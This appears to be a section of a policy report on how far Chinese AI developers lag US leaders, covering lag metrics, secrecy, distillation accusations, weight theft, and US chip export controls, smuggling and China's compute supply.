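The argument is strongest for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Its authors are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that go beyond imitation. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For instance, arithmetic makes up very little of human text, so a model could predict text well overall and still be bad at arithmetic.

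A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, proved that the result depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually closes. If it has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

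Both can happen to the same two models. Suppose a follower always makes twice as many errors per step as the leader, and one error ruins a task. At first, the leader makes errors on 0.5% of steps and the follower on 1%. Later, these rates fall to 0.05% and 0.1%.

| Measure | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, at first | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5 points |
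| Task length with 50% success, at first | 138 steps | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| Task length with 50% success, later | 1,386 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps |

People who need only ten-step tasks will soon hardly notice the difference between the leader's model and a follower's, but the difference will keep growing for those who want to hand over whole projects. Which measure suits transformative AI depends on what the measure is for. If the danger or benefit begins once a model can do a particular thing, a follower's model will eventually do it too. A lead can remain valuable if the leader and follower are competing directly, or if it matters how long a research project a model can handle.

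The lag in months does not depend on this choice. At the growth rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a developer on a fixed budget advances about 55% as fast as the leader, so after ten years it is where the leader was after five and a half. Its lag keeps growing even when the gap in test scores is shrinking. To keep the lag constant, a follower has to increase its compute as fast as the leader does.

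### What secrecy can slow

Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they used to. When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). OpenAI released its first language model openly, but from GPT-3 onwards it and much of the industry kept their training procedures secret.

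As companies published less, staff moving between them became more important in spreading methods. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought efficiency improvements were spreading mainly this way. A company can limit how many people know a whole method, but those who leave still remember what worked. Stolen research code could be more useful than any one person's memory, because it contains exact settings and may come with records of failed experiments. If a company protected its code, rivals would have to repeat some of those experiments, making it more expensive to catch up.

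Mertens and colleagues found some sign that such knowledge stays inside companies. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, and the study suggests that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But two models from the same company could also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so company secrets explain only part of the variation.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much secrecy adds to a follower's lag. If a follower learns every new method six months late and its compute does not grow, its lag increases by the full six months. With *k* = 10 and *r* = 10, the lag rises from 12 months to 18. If both developers' compute grows fivefold a year, the follower makes up part of the delay, and its lag rises from 7 months to about 10.5.

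Followers can catch up even if the leader keeps its methods secret, because chips still get cheaper and followers may find the same methods independently. Another company may also publish an equivalent method, as DeepSeek did with R1. Hiding even the fact that a capability is possible would require the leader to give up the revenue from selling it.

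## Copying a model: distillation and theft

If a leader sells access to its model, rivals can learn from the model even if the leader keeps its methods secret. In *distillation*, a developer sends tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. The developer still has to start from a pre-trained model, but avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

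Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do something similar. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model on a large scale without permission.

### What a student model learns

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can write new training examples, write out its step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most on hard tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether the student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language.

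DeepSeek's work provides some of the best public evidence of how much a student model gains from distillation. It used R1's answers to train smaller models, including four built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Active parameters are those the model uses at any one time.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
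|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pre-training compute for GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. It distrusts such large compute savings on single benchmarks, because a student can learn a test's style without becoming much more capable in general. Factual knowledge seems to transfer less well. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled, often do worse than the full models on tasks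 that require a lot of recall.

A student model rarely surpasses its teacher by imitation alone, because it learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills and gets no good examples of tasks the teacher cannot do. To go further, it needs reinforcement learning of its own. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, thinks developers also need this kind of training to make a model reason well across many settings. If the teacher only grades the student's answers, the student has more room to improve, since it can find solutions the teacher would not have produced.

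Distillation therefore mostly helps followers catch up. It can also indirectly help them overtake the leader, because a follower that is close behind needs a smaller innovation of its own to get ahead.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, reports appeared that it had distilled an OpenAI model, and OpenAI said it had evidence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at the claim and could not say whether it was accurate.

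Anthropic published the first detailed figures a year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares the number of exchanges in the two reports.

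| Company | February report | September report | Period covered in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
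| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

In between, Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5 to people affiliated with Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two Alibaba figures cannot be added together. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models', and kept exchanges for training.

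The US government made its own accusations. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign groups, mostly in China. In July, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026), a senior official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named StepFun and five companies that were also on Anthropic's list.

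At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

Published replies to the accusations mostly dispute the accusers' motive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation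 attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Chinese developers probably collected American models' answers on a large scale. Anthropic reports that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. OpenAI and Google have described similar activity, although Google did not name anyone. But *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, points out that the counts of this activity come from the companies and that nobody has independently verified them.

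It is much less clear which answers went into which models. The security agencies list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both came out after R1 and its May 2025 update, so they could have contributed only to later versions of V3. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report says Moonshot mainly targeted Claude Opus. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up after running into Fable's safeguards. The agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish, but their public account is not enough to establish where K3's abilities came from.

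The law is also unsettled. These campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service, but Anthropic has asked for legislation to make clear that they are illegal.

### How many months distillation removes

No published experiment measures how much distillation shortens the lag. CNAS explains that such an experiment would require a Chinese developer to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

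The amounts of data are large enough to matter. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion. Even a third of this would be about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's own set of worked examples, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, though not larger "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS writes. The exchanges were also split very unevenly. DeepSeek had only 150,000 of them, or 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length.

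In the most useful estimate of the effect, Epoch AI guesses with low confidence that distillation lets a follower get close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the upper limit on what distillation saved in that case.

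The formula for falling training costs can turn such a saving into months. If distillation divides the compute a follower needs by *s*, then:

months removed = 12 × ln(*s*) / ln(*r* × *g*)

As before, *r* is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, and *g* is the yearly growth in both developers' compute. The table assumes *g* is 5. Epoch AI's estimate of 10 for *r* may already include some gains from distillation, so the last column uses the older estimate of 3.

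| Compute saved by distillation | Months removed if *r* = 10 | Months removed if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 3 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 5 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 7 |
| 10-fold | 7 | 10 |

If "several times" means three to five, distillation shortens the lead by about three to seven months. This rough calculation may overstate the effect, because distillation does little to reduce the compute a follower spends on experiments. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

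The security agencies make some of the strongest claims. They call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development and write that it significantly shortens the companies' timelines, but they don't say by how much. Anthropic attributes Chinese progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. It also reports that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it has not published the size of those gains. Its forecast of a 12 to 24 month American lead assumes that the government closes off both distillation and access to chips, so the forecast does not show the effect of distillation alone.

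CNAS infers that distillation has a large effect because the companies would hardly put so much effort into something that did not work. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". That supports the view that distillation is useful, but not any particular number of months.

Other evidence suggests a more limited effect. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot released the strongest Chinese model that summer. Some of Alibaba's gains may have come too late to show by then, and the counts include only exchanges Anthropic detected. SCSP puts the American lead on the ECI at about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 that November. The security agencies say the campaigns had started by late 2024, so distillation did not stop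 Chinese developers from falling further behind in 2025.

A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses cannot settle the question either. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on abstract puzzles than on a public coding test. CNAS notes that a gap like this could mean that coding skill is easier to distil, or that Chinese developers prioritised skills they could sell.

The evidence therefore best supports an answer of a few months. That is a large share of a four-to-eight-month lag, but compute and their own research probably explain more of why Chinese developers have stayed so close.

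### Stolen weights

Officials often call distillation theft, but the accusations above involve only a model's answers. A thief who copied the weights would get the whole model, including skills that its owner blocks customers from using. The thief could also see the model's full reasoning and distill from the model without limit.

A thief could copy a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, since the model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the owner limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than 18 days, which would give the owner time to notice. The thief would also need suitable chips and software to run the model. If a state had a data centre ready, the developer's lead over it with that model could shrink from months to days or weeks.

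After the theft of a model, the leader would still have its research staff, its chips and any newer model in training. But the thief could continue training from the leader's recent model instead of its own.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kinds of attack that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
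| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime groups or insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

Developers seldom publish a rating on this scale, so outsiders must infer one. The stricter security standard that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That standard falls short of SL4 and does not fully meet SL3, though Anthropic may have improved its security in the 18 months since. RAND's researchers thought in 2024 that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. The first transformative AI would be an obvious target for a state's highest-priority operations, which only SL5 is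 meant to stop.

### If the leader keeps its model inside

A follower cannot distil a model it has no access to. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Companies that sell access can reduce what a distiller learns. Claude, for example, now shows customers only a summary of its reasoning. The security agencies recommend giving subtly altered answers to suspected distillers.

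When one company withholds a model, rivals can still distill other companies' models. GPT-5.5, which had similar gains in hacking, went on sale within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the security agencies write that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from it by the middle of the year. According to Anthropic, after Z.ai gave up on Fable, it turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Withholding a model therefore offers protection only until another company sells access to a similar one, which among American companies has typically taken a few months or less.

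If a leader kept transformative AI internal, its followers could distill only the best models still on sale. They would keep what they had already learned through distillation, so their lag would grow only gradually. Suppose a follower is eight months behind, and would be 12 months behind without distillation. If every company ahead of it stopped selling new models, its lag might drift towards 12 months as the old models became less useful to distill. A leader could recover some of the revenue it lost by not selling access to its AI if it sold what the AI produced, such as drugs or chip designs. These would reveal far less than billions of tokens of answers and reasoning.

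Followers could still learn the leader's methods from departing staff or discover them independently. They could also steal the weights, and the more valuable the hidden model, the more effort a state would put into taking it. Suppose the leader would stay 12 months ahead without theft, but a rival has a 5% chance each month of stealing the model and can run it immediately. The leader then has a 54% chance of keeping its lead for the full 12 months, and the lead lasts about nine months on average. Outcomes would vary widely around that average, since a theft in the second month would end the lead within two months.

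Even then, a thief with fewer chips would not be the leader's equal, because it could run fewer copies of the stolen model.

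## US chip export controls and China's supply of compute

How many chips a Chinese developer can get depends partly on the US government. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have still been obtaining Nvidia's chips by smuggling them, renting them in other countries and, since December 2025, buying some under licence.

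### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia first designs the chip, using specialised software that comes mostly from American suppliers. To print the design onto silicon, a factory needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern with light, and many other machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. The resulting piece of silicon, called a die, needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) beside it. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. Packaging joins the dies and the memory into one unit, ready to go into a server.

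| Step | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Huawei and others design their own AI chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC is several years behind TSMC |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No access to ASML's most advanced machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Production is at an early stage |
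| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Building up the advanced kind |

The United States dominates chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking machine. It extends its controls to the other steps of chip production through the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of their chipmaking machines. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei can use only 5–7 nanometre-class production, according to Epoch AI.

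### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. The rule measured a chip's speed by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs per second by the number of bits in each. BIS later named this measure *total processing performance* (TPP). Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

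The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second but kept nearly all their computing power. The rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below.

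A year later, BIS amended that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and dropped the connection test. The amended rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a *performance density* (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A band of somewhat weaker chips faced lighter controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just below that band.

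In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the authority of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered practically all HBM then in production. This made it harder for Huawei to build its own chips, because it had relied on imported memory.

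The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. About 20 close allies would have faced few limits, while most other countries would have had quotas, typically 790 million TPP (total processing performance) each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

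In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because of the chip's fast memory and connections. It reversed course in July. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales so that China would again ship materials essential to the supply chain. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20. GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit* reports that Nvidia had licences that autumn but had not shipped any H20s.

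### What American companies may sell in December 2026

President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025. BIS set out the terms the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now decide case by case whether to license sales to buyers in China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If a chip reaches either limit, they presume they will refuse the license. The TPP figures in the table are calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds.

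| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Licence for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The seller must show that the exports will not delay any American order and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. These terms apply only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese-owned company in another country still faces a presumption of denial, even for an H200. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such companies need a licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has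 Limits*.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached China under these terms. That is a little over 1% of the three million that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned would, if delivered in 2026, give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* is right that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster, American officials were not the only obstacle.

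The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chip rentals. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips abroad if the owner was not Chinese. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The limit applies to the combined chips of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between connected buildings.

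Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is enough to run a model for many customers but far too little to train a frontier model. Data centres that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Lutnick judged that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, has now been formally rescinded.

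Some of this may change. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, and Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures. Congress is considering further controls.

### How much compute China has

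*H100-equivalents* are a unit for comparing different chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's number of H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. The measure ignores memory, connections between chips, and software, which are often worse for Chinese chips, so it may overstate how well they perform.

China had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and the United States about 75%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The study used public data on more than 500 systems up to early 2025, so it could have missed many Chinese systems, whose owners have good reasons not to disclose restricted chips. It also counts chips by location, so a data centre in Malaysia used mainly by Chinese customers does not add to China's share.

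A newer count, in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about 22% of the capacity counted worldwide, and the United States' at 56 gigawatts, about 50%. China's share of AI compute is probably well below 22%, because these figures include data centres that do no AI work and Chinese chips perform fewer calculations for each unit of electricity.

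Output of new chips is much more lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the chips Huawei produces have roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Huawei can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them in one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the system can do almost twice as many calculations per second as the comparable Nvidia system, which has about a fifth as many chips. This helps a company that needs one fast system, but it uses up scarce chips sooner and doesn't increase China's total computing power.

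Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, the amount of compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory will rise from almost three times Huawei's to nine times. At the 2028 figures, Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia (1/11 × 1/9). Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei would raise that only to about 11%.

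The same multiplication for 2026 gives a gap of about 200-fold, not 25-fold, so the estimates must measure different things. Perhaps the memory comparison leaves out HBM that Huawei imported before the December 2024 rule and is still using.

In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

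### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI used satellite images to tell which buildings were running, from signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 megawatts of power. The estimate depends on assumptions about which chips are inside and how full the racks are.

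That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site and the world's largest AI data centre (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). This implies that Colossus 2 has over 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The gap is easier to compare with the lags between models when it is measured in time. In Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centre at each date, Elon Musk's first Colossus took the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore reached its present size about two years after the leading site passed that size. Since August 2024, the record has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record kept doubling at that pace until then, Horinger would fall to about 3% of the largest site's size.

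Chinese models are only months behind US ones, so their developers have not had to wait for sites like Horinger. They can train on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, and they do not need the world's largest data centre to build a good model. Horinger is better evidence of what China could do with only its own chips.

### Smuggled chips

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His testimony was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of it.

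The largest estimate of the volume comes from SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power that Horinger uses. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be enough for roughly a million H100s, or 25 times the number of H200s delivered under licence. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power.

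Most of the data behind the estimate is private, and SemiAnalysis sells it to subscribers. The rest is public trade statistics. Servers arriving in China through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary ones. These prices are better evidence than the mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese records, in which China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so an ordinary server that passed through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch.

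Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Licensed H200s could explain some of it, but 40,000 of them in eight-chip servers that cost $400,000 each would be worth only $2 billion. The statistics are evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't come close to confirming the figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

The best-known case shows how uncertain the individual counts are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told the committee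 that Nvidia had found no proof against the company, and the Justice Department is investigating.

Moonshot, the strongest Chinese developer, may have gained access to some restricted chips. Chinese financing documents indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

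### Chips rented abroad

Renting was the simpler route because it was mostly legal until November. Megaspeed, for example, put Nvidia servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Malaysia was a key source of compute for China's leading developers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Parekh's *AI* (2026).

No good public count of rented chips exists. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, but the split is unclear. The reaction to the November rule also indicates the scale. Customers or operators have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business tracked by SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries.

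Closing this route would hurt Chinese developers more than the licensed H200 sales have helped them, but it may not close completely. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. An operator could also serve Chinese customers from many separate sites, each below the 12 million TPP limit.

### Stockpiles and Chinese-made chips

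Before each rule took effect, Chinese companies could buy the chips and parts it would later cover. A forum commenter under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimated that Huawei had enough imported dies and memory for about 1.1 million chips. If all of these became Ascend 910Cs, their combined computing speed would equal that of around 870,000 H100s, based on SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix. Huawei has been using up this stock, and once it runs out, production will depend on SMIC's factories and Chinese memory.

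Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950 series, are not especially fast. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger to hold about 76,000 of them and add 37,000 H100-equivalents, so each is worth about half an H100. But TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, the chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

DeepSeek's statement concerns running a finished model, and training one has been harder. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the difficulty to software. Nvidia's CUDA tools are mature, while the Chinese alternatives are buggier, less stable and more poorly documented. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers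 to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, the software problems are no longer enough to prevent a large training run, though they may still make one slower and more expensive.

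### Why training chips and running chips matter differently

A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips together for weeks. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections delay the whole cluster and a single failure can interrupt the run. Slow connections and failures matter less when running a model, because a small group of chips can hold one copy and answer requests without waiting for the rest of the data centre. If one group fails, another can take over its requests.

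A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone restricts training a model much more than running it, which is why the rules for the H20 and H200 also consider memory bandwidth. To write each token for a single user, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. If these take up 40 gigabytes, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, can write 100 tokens per second, while an H100, which reads 3,350, can write about 84. The H20 is slightly faster here even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. In training, the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so its calculation speed matters more and the H100 can be nearly seven times as fast.

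A follower's training chips largely determine how soon it can match the leader's model. Its chips for running models determine how many copies it can then run and how much it can earn from customers. But a supply of one kind can ease a shortage of the other. Suppose a company has 100,000 Nvidia chips and uses 60,000 of them to serve customers. If it moves half of that work to Huawei chips, it has 70,000 Nvidia chips for training instead of 40,000. By the earlier formula for lags, with *r* = 10 and *g* = 5, this 75% increase in training compute would shorten the lag by a little under two months.

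Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model has to attempt a very large number of problems during training, and generating those attempts is the same kind of work as serving customers. A follower could run much of this work on chips that would be poor at the rest of training.

SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to lead Chinese developers to train more inside China and run more of their models abroad. They can still serve customers from many small rented sites within the limit, but a frontier training run needs far more than 760 H200s in one linked cluster. The best Nvidia chips already in China, licensed or smuggled, would become more valuable for training, and Huawei would have to supply a growing share of the rest.

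## Whether the controls have lengthened China's lag

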